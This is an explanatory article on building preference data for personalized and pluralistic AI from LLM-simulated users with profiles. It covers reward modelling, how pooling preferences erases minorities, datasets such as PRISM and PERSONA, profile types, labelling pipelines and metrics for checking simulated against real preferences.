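# Simulated users with detailed profiles as a source of preference data for personalized and pluralistic AI

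## What is a simulated user, and why use one to collect preferences?

A simulated user is a large language model (the generator) paired with a written description of a person (the profile). One generator with a thousand profiles makes a thousand simulated users. Researchers show the generator a profile, a question and two possible answers, and ask which answer that person would prefer. They store the generator's choice as if the person had made it.

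Simulated users are a source of training data. Developers train chat assistants on records of which answers people preferred, but most of those records leave out who the people were. This is a serious problem for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI serve people with different values and tastes and not only an average user, because developers need to know who preferred what. Few datasets hold that information about real people. Simulated users can supply it in almost any quantity and for very little money, provided their choices reflect those of the people they represent.

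### From preference pairs to a reward model

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the answer someone prefers. Suppose the prompt asks how a mortgage works. Answer A explains it in four plain sentences, and answer B takes a page, with exceptions and a worked example. Neither answer is wrong. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the label is relative, so the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one.

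A reward model turns a large pile of such labels into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that people would like more. The numbers get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a judge picks A is

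P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being chosen, scores of 2 and 1 give it 73 percent, and scores of 3 and 1 give it 88 percent. Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from choices. For each labeled pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the person chose. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

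Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. DPO raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model the developers started from. It is still based on the Bradley-Terry formula.

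### How pooling erases a minority

If 100 people compare the two mortgage answers, 70 might prefer A and 30 prefer B. A standard reward model takes in the prompt and the answer but not the person, so it has to fit a single difference in score to all 100 labels. The best fit is the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. This number preserves the split, since putting it back into the formula gives 70 percent. But the developer then trains the assistant to get the highest score, so it always gives everyone A, including the 30 people who prefer B. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove the general result and point out that a split of 51 to 49 would have the same effect.

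In practice, developers also penalize the assistant for straying from the model they started with. This can protect the 30 percent who prefer B, but more or less by accident. Under the standard objective, the best assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to its probability in the starting model times e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained assistant gives A 70 percent of the time, which happens to match the population's split. With the same starting model and β at 0.1, it gives A about 4,800 times as often as B. If the starting model instead gives B 90 percent of the time and β is 1, the trained assistant gives A only 21 percent of the time, although most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse" and show that the starting model's bias carries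 over to the trained assistant even when the reward model is perfect.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the same problem in terms of the data. They call the labeler's identity hidden context because it affects the label but is never given to the reward model. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This rule doesn't account for how much people care about the outcome. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives poorer students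 of information they need to see how they can afford college. More generally, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences amounts to some collective decision rule, whether or not the developer meant to pick one.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who matches no real person well. In her example, 60 percent of people want directness and 40 percent want caveats. If people also split 60/40 on formality and on length, and the three preferences are independent, an assistant built to majority taste fully suits only 22 percent of them. That share shrinks with each further split. Some disagreement should not be accommodated, because some labels are mistakes and some people prefer flattery or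 false claims. Gârbacea accepts that personalization risks filter bubbles and manipulation, and wants limits on it that apply to every user.

### Covering a population and fitting a person

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do better than always giving A. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question at once. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would, which here means A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. A steerably pluralistic model takes on whatever perspective it is told to reflect. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes, personalization is of the steerable kind, and the perspective is a single user's.

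A model can cover the range of preferences in a population and still fit individual people badly. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer answer B. If the assistant gives A to a random 70 percent and B to the rest, only 58 percent of people get the answer they prefer, compared with 70 percent if everyone gets A. Matching the proportions does not help individuals unless the model also has information about who is asking. A personalized reward model uses that information, scoring each answer based on the person as well as the prompt. To train one, a developer needs preference data that includes something about the person who chose, along with the prompt and the two answers.

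Simulated users also have to meet different standards depending on whether they stand in for a population or for its individual members. In the mortgage example, it is enough for the population that 30 of the 100 simulated users pick B, but to stand in for individuals, those 30 must be the ones modeled on the people who pick B.

### What human data exist

The main public source of preferences tied to individuals is PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Over a month at the end of 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings. Each person first filled in a survey about their background, such as age, work and religion, and about how much various qualities in an AI mattered to them. In it they also wrote a short text about their values and a "constitution", the researchers' term for a few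 sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Six conversations followed, two on any subject, two on something close to the person's values and two on something controversial where they live. The participant wrote the opening prompt, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating links to the survey of the person who gave it.

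The participants did disagree. Nearly all of them wanted an AI to be factual, but their answers on whether it should reflect their own values covered the whole scale, with an average of 54 out of 100. In the American sample, no model was the first choice of more than 45 percent. Because people chose their own subjects, some of this disagreement could reflect what they asked about rather than what they liked. But the differences in taste remained when Kirk and colleagues looked at clusters of almost identical prompts from different people. One cluster, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

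PRISM has the kinds of gaps that lead people to try simulating users. Its participants all speak English and tend to be White, Western and educated. Each conversation belongs to one person, so no two people rate the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out. There is also little data per person, as half the participants gave 19 comparisons or fewer.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built a larger collection, Community Alignment, which has about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of it is in languages other than English, the median participant gave 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. The project also found a problem that more participants would not have solved. People can only choose among the answers they are shown, and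 those answers come from language models that resemble one another. Someone grieving may want a reply that speaks to their faith, but if all four candidates are secular, their choice cannot record that preference. The same limit applies to simulated users. Across 21 models, the English answers covered the values of only 41 percent of the people surveyed, so Zhang and colleagues had one model write several deliberately different answers to each prompt.

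Such datasets are rare partly because of wages, though these matter less than one might guess. PRISM paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or some £16,000 for all 1,500 people, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. The larger expense is collecting new labels for each generation of models. Lambert explains that these are needed because labels are most useful when they compare answers from the model in training or a close relative of it, and a small commercial contract for them runs to about half a million dollars. The PRISM ratings cover models from 2023 that were instructed to keep their replies under 50 words. Learning how the same people rate a newer model requires finding them again, as *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did with 530 of them two years later.

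Simulated users are always available, so every new method can be evaluated by the same judges. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *PERSONA* for building a synthetic population. Simulated users are also cheaper than people. Lambert puts the cost of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and the cost of a label from an AI model at less than a cent. At those prices, twenty labels for each of a million users would cost at least 20 million dollars from people and under 200,000 from an AI model.

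### What goes into a profile

Only the profile distinguishes one simulated user from another. Profiles range from a single line to many pages. The table shows five kinds for one invented woman, ordered roughly from least to most detailed.

| Kind of profile | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Demographics | Woman, 61, retired, married, lives in Leeds |
| Trait list | The same, plus: conscientious, introverted, thrifty, distrusts experts, collects old maps |
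| Life narrative | Several pages on how she grew up above a shop, kept its accounts for thirty years and once lost her savings on bad advice |
| Her own words | "Tell me straight, and say so when you don't know" |
| Past choices | In 19 earlier comparisons she took the shorter answer 14 times |

Her demographics give the generator little basis for predicting which mortgage explanation she would want. The trait list helps more but is still ambiguous, since a thrifty person who distrusts experts might want every exception spelled out or might lose patience with a page of them. The narrative is more detailed, but the thirty years of bookkeeping and the lost savings suggest opposite preferences. All three describe who she is, and the generator has to infer what she likes. The last two kinds of profile are more direct evidence of what she likes, and here both favor the short answer.

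They are not infallible either. In PRISM, the qualities people said they wanted in an AI when surveyed correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular model, although Kirk and colleagues suspect that the design of the task is partly responsible. Past choices are probably the most direct evidence of taste, but collecting them requires asking the person, which is the expense that simulation was supposed to avoid. Researchers therefore have a reason to use profiles that are easy to produce in bulk, but these leave the most for the generator to fill in.

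### Whose preferences?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels have little noise but a lot of bias. The difference matters more here than in ordinary training. When a thousand real people give their preferences, many of their mistakes cancel out, but a thousand simulated users all share one generator. That generator has a default preference, which is the answer it picks when it gets no profile. If the default leans towards long and careful answers, all thousand users can lean the same way, and adding more profiles won't cancel the bias.

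Disagreement among simulated users isn't reassuring in itself either. Suppose 30 of the 100 pick the long mortgage answer. Their profiles may hold real clues about what such people want, and the generator may have used them well. Or the generator may have made everyone with a degree pick the long answer, because that is how educated people come across in the text it learned from. The dataset would contain the same 30 labels for B with the same 30 profiles attached in both cases, and a reward model would learn from either. Only a comparison with real people can show whether the disagreement matches theirs or is a product of the model that plays the users.

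## How are profiles turned into preference labels?

A dataset of simulated preferences needs people, questions, pairs of answers and a rule for deciding which answer wins. The rule varies between projects. In PERSONA, the synthetic population mentioned earlier, GPT-4 writes one answer to suit the person, and the dataset records that answer as the winner without having the simulated user choose between the two.

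### How PERSONA builds its people

Castricato and colleagues build the profiles from a published sample of individual records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. These records show which characteristics occur together, while ordinary census tables mostly give separate totals, such as the number of people over 65 and the number of veterans. The researchers pick characteristics that are unlikely to clash, combine them into a demographic profile, and have GPT-4 check for remaining contradictions, such as a child who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars. About 8.5 percent of profiles fail and are replaced. The filter depends on how plausible GPT-4 rates a profile, and some real people would probably fail it too.

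A script then draws levels of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a standard questionnaire. Core values, quirks and mannerisms come from a list the researchers compiled by hand. GPT-4 fills in details such as lifestyle and pastimes, which proved hard to generate by script because they have to fit everything else about the person. It works from a few broad categories per profile to keep the results varied.

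The finished population has 1,586 people, each with up to 33 attributes. One is a 73-year-old retired manager born in the Philippines, a Democrat with an income of $178,900. She gardens, talks with her hands, and scores very high on extraversion and low on agreeableness. Another is a ten-year-old who hums while concentrating and is listed as "Too young to have political views". Neither profile describes how the person likes answers to be written.

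The questions come from PRISM, the collection of real conversations described earlier. Castricato and colleagues took its 8,011 opening prompts and dropped those with no question mark or fewer than five words. They then used GPT-4 to remove prompts it classified as unlikely to divide people, which left 3,868. The pipeline matches simulated people with prompts at random, so the ten-year-old can be paired with a question about abortion. The matching is deliberately random because PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, and a model trained on such data could learn which group tends to raise a subject and cater to that group.

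Each person gets 150 prompts from a pool of 3,000 and 50 from the remaining 868, which the researchers keep out of training to test whether a model works on new prompts. With one pair of answers per prompt, that makes 200 pairs per person and 317,200 in total, half of them for training. Each prompt in the larger pool goes to about 79 people on average.

### From a prompt to a labeled pair

Castricato and colleagues used a rewriting technique called Direct Principle Feedback to turn profiles into preference labels. They avoided the usual method, which is to sample several answers from a model and have each simulated user rank them, because the strong models of the time had already been trained on pooled preferences and their answers might be too similar for the users to disagree about.

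An invented profile might describe a 47-year-old plumber in Toledo, Ohio, who is married with two teenagers. He is conservative, conscientious, and not very open to new experiences, and he restores motorcycles and keeps every receipt. He is assigned the prompt "Should cities charge people to drive downtown at rush hour?"

GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the profile. If the question is about congestion charges, for example, it might write 150 words explaining that they have reduced traffic in London and Stockholm, that they can burden people on low incomes, and that the right choice depends on a city's priorities. Castricato and colleagues treat this answer as what a "representative" user would get.

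GPT-4 then receives the profile and criticizes its own answer from the plumber's point of view. It might object that the answer treats driving as a habit, when a man with a van full of tools can't take the bus, and that it never mentions what the charge would cost him. Finally, GPT-4 rewrites the answer to address the critique. It is told to be subtle and not to refer to anything in the profile, so the new answer doesn't mention plumbing: "A charge does thin out traffic, but people who have to drive for work pay it every day. Before supporting one, find out the daily cost, whether work vehicles get a discount, and where the money goes."

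The dataset stores the profile, the prompt, the rewrite as the chosen answer, and the original as the rejected one. The plumber's preference for the rewrite is an assumption. A real plumber might have preferred the balanced original, or liked the rewrite only because it was short.

Now suppose a 26-year-old nurse who cycles to work gets the same prompt. Her rewrite emphasizes cleaner air and safer streets, and it is again recorded as preferred over a generic answer. The nurse and the plumber want different things, but the dataset has no case where they choose differently between the same two answers, because everyone in the population is recorded as preferring their own tailored answer to an untailored one.

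Every profile also gets the same critique prompt, which includes the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers" and a warning that they will hate a long one. The rewriting prompt then requires an answer with fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 always complied, a reward model could label every pair correctly by picking the shorter answer, without using the profiles. A developer who trained a personalized reward model on these pairs might therefore see excellent accuracy from a model that had learned nothing about people.

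Castricato and colleagues checked the labels by having a generator play the person and compare the two answers. It picked the rewrite 96 percent of the time. At that rate it would overturn about 12,700 of the 317,200 labels, which is tolerable. But the 96 percent could mean either that the rewrites suit the people they were written for or that the judge picks concise, revised answers whatever the profile. Telling these apart would require running the same judge with no profile, or with someone else's. GPT-4 also wrote the rewrites that it judged.

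A separate test did vary the profiles. For each attribute, the researchers built 40 small personas from three other attributes, made a second version of each with the attribute added, and measured how well the two versions agreed on 20 questions. No single attribute dominated, which is some evidence that a generator's choices depend on the whole profile. However, PERSONA's labels don't come from such choices.

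### Where the disagreement enters

In a dataset made by rewriting, people differ only in what the generator writes for them. The developer has to assume that the generator's rewrites suit each person, and that people prefer answers that suit them. Both assumptions are plausible, but if the generator associates plumbers with disliking congestion charges, the answer it writes for a plumber will reflect that association and be labeled as the one the plumber prefers.

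An alternative is to write the answers first and let the simulated users choose between them. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this to test a method of blending specialist models for individual users. The specialists, an equal blend of them and 20 random blends all answer the same 250 inputs, and a language model given a persona description then compares the answers in pairs. The plumber and the nurse can now see the same two answers and prefer different ones. A developer who labels this way assumes that people judge the same answers differently, and that the language model's judgments will change when its profile does.

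This method needs answers that differ in ways people care about. The specialists and their random blends provide some variety, but two samples from one chat assistant may be too similar for the profile to have much effect on the label. The generator's default preference can then determine the labels for most pairs.

A third approach is to name the qualities that people might care about and compute the preference from them. Each user has a weight for each quality, positive for things they like and negative for things they dislike, and an answer's value to that user is the weighted sum of its scores:

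value = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

Suppose the short mortgage answer from the previous section scores 2 on brevity and 0.5 on thoroughness, and the page-long one scores 0 and 2. A user with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on thoroughness values the answers at 2 and 0 and picks the short one. A user with weights of 0.2 and 1 values them at 0.9 and 2 and picks the long one. With weights of 0.7 and 1, the values are 1.9 and 2, nearly a tie.

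*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) defines synthetic users by the qualities they like and dislike in a response. For each quality, a language model writes pairs of responses that differ only in that quality. The researchers convert the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text, and use the average difference between the high and low versions as the direction of that quality. They then give each user positive weights on a few of the ten most independent qualities and negative weights on a few others, rejecting candidates whose tastes are too similar to those of existing users. The users have no personal details such as age or job, and no model role-plays them.

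When researchers define simulated users by a list of qualities, they know exactly how much the users disagree and about what, so they can test whether a reward model recovers that disagreement. But the users can only disagree for reasons the researchers put on the list. For example, no simulated user can dislike an answer because it reminds them of a former boss.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of splitting preferences into separate dimensions. It trains models on different rewards and merges their weights to suit a combination of preferences. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses dimensions on a much larger scale to create the Multifaceted Collection, the training data for its model Janus. It starts with four broad dimensions (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness)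 and divides them into 18 narrower dimensions and 107 values. Each value is a written description of something a good answer should have.

For each of about 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo used these examples to invent three new sets of values suited to the task. For an instruction to write a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer, one set describes someone who wants code first, understands basic programming, would like to see several solutions and cares about ethical coding. GPT-4 Turbo turned each set into a system message, the standing instructions a chat model reads before the user's prompt, and then wrote an answer to match. Each preference pair consists of an answer written for one set of values and an answer written for another.

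That last choice fixes a weakness in PERSONA's rule. If the plumber's rejected answer were the one written for the nurse, and the nurse's were the one written for the plumber, a reward model would have to use the profiles to get both labels right. Both answers would be tailored, and they would be about equally long if the rewriting prompt asked for the same length, so only their fit to the user would distinguish them.

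Lee and colleagues also state the preferences outright, so the generator doesn't have to guess them from someone's job or age. This removes one opportunity for stereotyping. But no one knows which of the almost 200,000 system messages in the Multifaceted Collection describe preferences held by many people, a few, or nobody.

Of these methods, only having simulated users choose between existing answers can produce labels the developer didn't expect. Rewriting an answer fixes the winner before any comparison, and a weighted sum follows from the weights. Choice between existing answers is therefore the most informative method for testing whether simulated disagreement is real, but it is also the most exposed to the generator's own biases.

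### Life stories in place of trait lists

The profile can be a list of attributes or a story, however the labels are made. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) argue for stories. Their method, Anthology, prompts a language model with "Tell me about yourself" to generate a life story. One narrator, now in their sixties, grew up hungry in the backwoods. They remember their mother spending the grocery money on red roses at 29 cents a stem, when they would rather have had bread and milk but didn't dare protest.

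A trait list could record that this person grew up poor, but it would probably miss the resentment about the roses and the loyalty that kept them quiet. A narrative should add values and a manner of speaking that nobody thought to make into a category, and some indication of how traits combine. A story about how the thrifty woman from the previous section lost her savings could show whether she wants every exception spelled out, if it happened to include the right details.

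Moon and colleagues use base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. In their experience, assistants write short, evasive life stories and then answer questions in the same helpful voice, whoever they are supposed to be. To get a preference judgment, a researcher can give the model the life story, then the prompt and two answers marked A and B, and ask which answer the narrator would prefer. A base model responds by continuing the document, so it doesn't need the instruction to answer as the narrator that an assistant does.

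Later projects made the stories longer. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends them into interview transcripts, citing a psychological theory that people understand themselves through the story they tell about their past, present and future. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the same interview questions. One model answers them one at a time and is given all its earlier answers to keep the person consistent. A second model discards weak results.

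These life stories are fictional, so researchers need another way to connect them to a population. Moon and colleagues repeatedly ask the model demographic questions about each narrator and record how often each answer comes up. They then match narrators to real survey respondents. If the answers match a respondent's age group 90 percent of the time, party 60 percent and income bracket 50 percent, that pairing scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. An algorithm looks for the set of pairings with the highest total score. The resulting pool resembles the population in age, party and income, but may not resemble it in taste, because the model made up the rest of each story.

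Moon and colleagues tested the stories on opinion surveys, where the simulated answers came up to 18 percent closer to the real distribution than with other kinds of profile. Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to preference data in *Anamnesis*, a public platform with 34,907 such stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the funnier of two captions from the *New Yorker* caption contest, 20 times for each of 49 cartoons. The majority picked the real winner 59.2 percent of the time with life stories and 51 percent with short demographic profiles, which is about chance. With only 49 cartoons, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The average share of votes for the winning caption rose more clearly, from 52 percent with demographic profiles to 59.8 percent with life stories.

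This is encouraging, but the correct answer in that test was whatever the crowd had preferred, so an accurate simulation of someone with an unusual sense of humor would have lowered the score. The stories may have made the generator better at predicting what most people find funny. That is useful, but it is different from making 20 simulated users disagree the way 20 real people would.

Interviews with real people avoid the problem of invented lives. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They put each transcript into a generator's prompt and asked the generator to answer survey questions as that person. In the current version of the study, the generator is Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows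 how often its answers matched the person's on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

| What the generator received | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
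| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: the most common answer, for everyone* | 59.3% |
| *For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later* | 79.5% |

The interviews helped a good deal, while demographics barely beat giving everyone the most common answer. But a bullet-point summary that kept the facts and removed the person's voice did almost as well as the full transcript, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing more about the person, and little from the narrative form. Park and colleagues also found that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, so a long profile helps when it covers topics relevant to the questions.

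The interview didn't improve predictions of how participants played games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generator's average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which compares a model's predictions with people's own answers to 25 dilemmas, similarly argues that interviews elicit traits and not "decision policies". Choosing between two explanations of a mortgage differs from both answering a survey question and playing a money game, so it isn't obvious which result carries over.

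### Preferences expressed over a conversation

Real users seldom compare two answers side by side. They ask for something and, if the answer annoys them, ask again. Some researchers therefore use the profile as background and let preferences emerge later, as the simulated user talks with an assistant. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 adult profiles based on census statistics. The profile attributes shape the simulated users' routines and ways of speaking, but the paper explicitly does not treat them as true preferences.

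*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline, PersonaGym. Each persona is a set of features and their values, such as "risk posture: risk-averse" or "explanation depth: answer only". The pipeline hides some features at random, because no real system has complete information about its users. A language model then turns the remaining features into a preference specification, a written instruction for how the user behaves and what they want.

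Three models then generate the conversation. The user model gets the specification and a task from a public dataset, and half the time it rephrases the task in the persona's style. The assistant model answers without access to the specification. The user model then responds to the answer and, if it is unsatisfactory, requests changes, and the assistant model tries again. A distractor model makes some of the user's messages messier. The mildest changes are typos and casual phrasing. It can also remove details, so that a request for a 200-word summary becomes a request for a short one "like last time", or make the user contradict themselves.

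Ma and colleagues label each assistant turn by what the simulated user does next. A turn is negative if the user sends a follow-up request and positive if the user ends the conversation. They used about 2,000 personas to produce more than 10,000 conversations, at about 25 cents each at GPT-5.2 prices, to train a model that rewrites a user's prompts before the assistant sees them. The labels aren't preference pairs, but one could make pairs by treating the answer that ended a conversation as better than the one the user complained about.

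The rule is a reasonable guess about behavior, and human raters agreed with 89 percent of the labels they checked. But people also stop because they have given up, or ask more because they are interested. PersonaGym has a feature for how often a user follows up, and a persona with the value "deep_dive" may generate negative labels by asking more questions out of curiosity.

One published conversation shows how much the user model adds to the profile. The persona is over 60, risk-averse, new to AI and a beginner with technology, yet prefers code in Rust, a programming language known to be difficult. The user asks for a review of a television series, and after the assistant reviews *Breaking Bad*, the user asks for examples of scenes, no major spoilers and a moment that is "less grim". The listed features don't include a dislike of spoilers, though a risk-averse person might have one. The profile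 also specifies very short queries, but the user's third message is about 70 words long. The complaints sound quite natural, but they come largely from the model's prediction of what a user might say next, and the labels depend on them.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, plan more of this in advance. Their user simulator lays out 10 to 14 sessions for each of 250 personas, including when a preference becomes doubtful or changes. For example, a simulated user who likes savory food might start exploring bakeries and later admit to enjoying sweets. As with the weighted sums, the researchers know these users' true preferences because they wrote them, so they can tell whether an assistant detected each change.

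### Checking the labels

When a generator does choose between two answers, the first thing to check is whether their order affected the choice, because language models often favor an answer for its position in the prompt. The standard remedy is to ask twice, swapping the answers the second time. If the simulated plumber picks the short mortgage answer both times, the researcher keeps the label. If he picks whichever answer comes first, the researcher discards the pair or records a tie. Asking once in random order, as Yu and colleagues did with the captions, takes half as many queries. Randomizing keeps the bias from favoring one answer overall, but the affected labels stay in the data as noise.

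Asking a simulated user the same question several times shows how firm its choice is. One user might pick the short answer in 20 draws out of 20 and another in 12, but a single stored label hides that difference. Researchers can keep the proportion or drop pairs where the choice is close. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* includes a pair only if the two answers' values differ by more than a set margin, so that numerical noise doesn't decide the label. With a margin of 0.5, the user who valued the mortgage answers at 1.9 and 2 would contribute no label for that pair.

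Dropping close calls makes the data cleaner, but it also makes the users look more opinionated than they were. Storing only the majority choice has a similar effect. If a user picks the short answer 70 percent of the time and the researcher records just "short", the fit to that pair keeps improving as the reward model widens the score gap between the two answers, so the model learns a mild preference as a strong one.

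Dey and colleagues add a jury of language models to filter out incoherent conversations and doubtful labels, and they report substantial agreement between the jury and human annotators. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* takes another routine precaution by reserving whole prompts, with all their answers, for testing, because the test is easier for a reward model that was trained on other answers to the same prompts.

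None of these checks can distinguish a simulated user's firm preference from the generator's own. Labels that come from the generator's default preference pass because they stay the same in both orders and in every draw. The labels most likely to fail are those where the profile only narrowly outweighed that default. A strict filter can therefore remove some of the disagreement that the profiles were meant to produce.

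## How can one tell whether a simulated user matches a real one?

The obvious test is to take real people who have already chosen between pairs of answers, give the model simulating them their profiles and the same pairs, and measure how often it picks the answer they picked. Researchers call this pairwise accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applies it to reward models and counts a pair as correct only if the person's chosen answer gets a strictly higher score, so a tie is an error. Pairwise accuracy is easy to compute, but it can be high even when simulated users reproduce none of the disagreement among real people.

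### Why accuracy misleads

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people prefer answer A and 30 prefer B. A judge that ignores the profiles and always picks A is right 70 percent of the time, but its simulated users never disagree with one another.

Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A and 30 prefer B. Always guessing A would be right 70 percent of the time. A judge that reads the profiles might be right about 65 of the people who prefer A and 10 of those who prefer B, raising accuracy to 75 percent. But it would be right about 93 percent of the majority and only 33 percent of the minority, whose preferences pooled data already fail to serve.

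Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The profile-reading judge picks A for 85 people, 65 who prefer A and 20 who prefer B, and picks B for the other 15. Assigning those same choices at random would match the real people 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64 percent of the time. The judge matches them 75 percent of the time, so its kappa is (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge that always picks A has a kappa of exactly 0.

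Another measure is how often two randomly chosen users disagree. If a share p of users picks A, the probability is 2p(1 − p). It is 0.42 for the real people and 0.26 for the users simulated by the profile-reading judge, so the simulated users disagree about 40 percent less often.

Kappa can also mislead when researchers pool many pairs. Datasets often show the two answers in random order, so the popular answer is A only half the time. Across the pool, a judge that always picks the popular answer therefore picks A and B equally often, as the real people do, and chance agreement drops to 0.5. If 70% of people prefer the popular answer in every pair, the judge's kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, although its simulated users never disagree with one another. To avoid this, researchers have to compute kappa across people for each pair separately and then average the results.

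Correlations have the same problem. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports one correlation across people for each question and another across questions for each person. Only the first shows whether a simulator can tell people apart. A simulator that gives everyone the average answer can still get a high correlation across questions, because some questions get higher answers than others.

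*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes two studies that evaluated the same simulated survey respondents with different measures and reached different conclusions. One found that the simulated respondents performed well, because their accuracy came close to people's agreement with their own earlier answers. The other computed correlations across people and found that the simulations captured differences between people poorly. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first test, the simulated respondents reached 89.0 percent of people's agreement with themselves, but giving everyone the average answer reached 92.6 percent. They also reviewed 52 papers that applied simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six checked whether the average answer would have done as well.

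When people rank several answers, researchers often compare the simulator's ranking with the person's using Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of answers the simulator ordered correctly minus the number it ordered wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs. If a person ranks them W, X, Y, Z and the simulator predicts X, W, Y, Z, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. If the simulator predicts W, Z, Y, X, three pairs are right and three are wrong, so tau is 0. Yet only the second prediction puts the person's favorite first. In PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues therefore also report how often the simulator identifies the favorite. Random guessing among four answers would do so 25 percent of the time.

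### Matching a population and matching its members

A population-level match means the simulated answers have the same distribution as the real ones. A common measure of the gap is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real shares for each answer. With two answers, it is the difference in the share picking A, so the profile-reading judge is off by 0.15. An individual-level match means each simulated user picks what the person behind the profile picked. The table compares four simulators of the same 100 people.

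| Simulator | Right about those who prefer A | Right about those who prefer B | Accuracy | Kappa | Share picking A | Chance that two users disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Reads the profiles | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75% | 0.31 | 85% | 0.26 |
| Correct split, assigned at random | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 58% | 0 | 70% | 0.42 |
| Correct split, assigned to the wrong people | 40 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 40% | −0.43 | 70% | 0.42 |

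The last simulator exactly matches the population's split and amount of disagreement, but predicts the wrong preference for 60 of the 100 people. Comparing distributions could not reveal these errors. A personalized reward model trained on the simulator's labels would learn to give many people the answer they like less.

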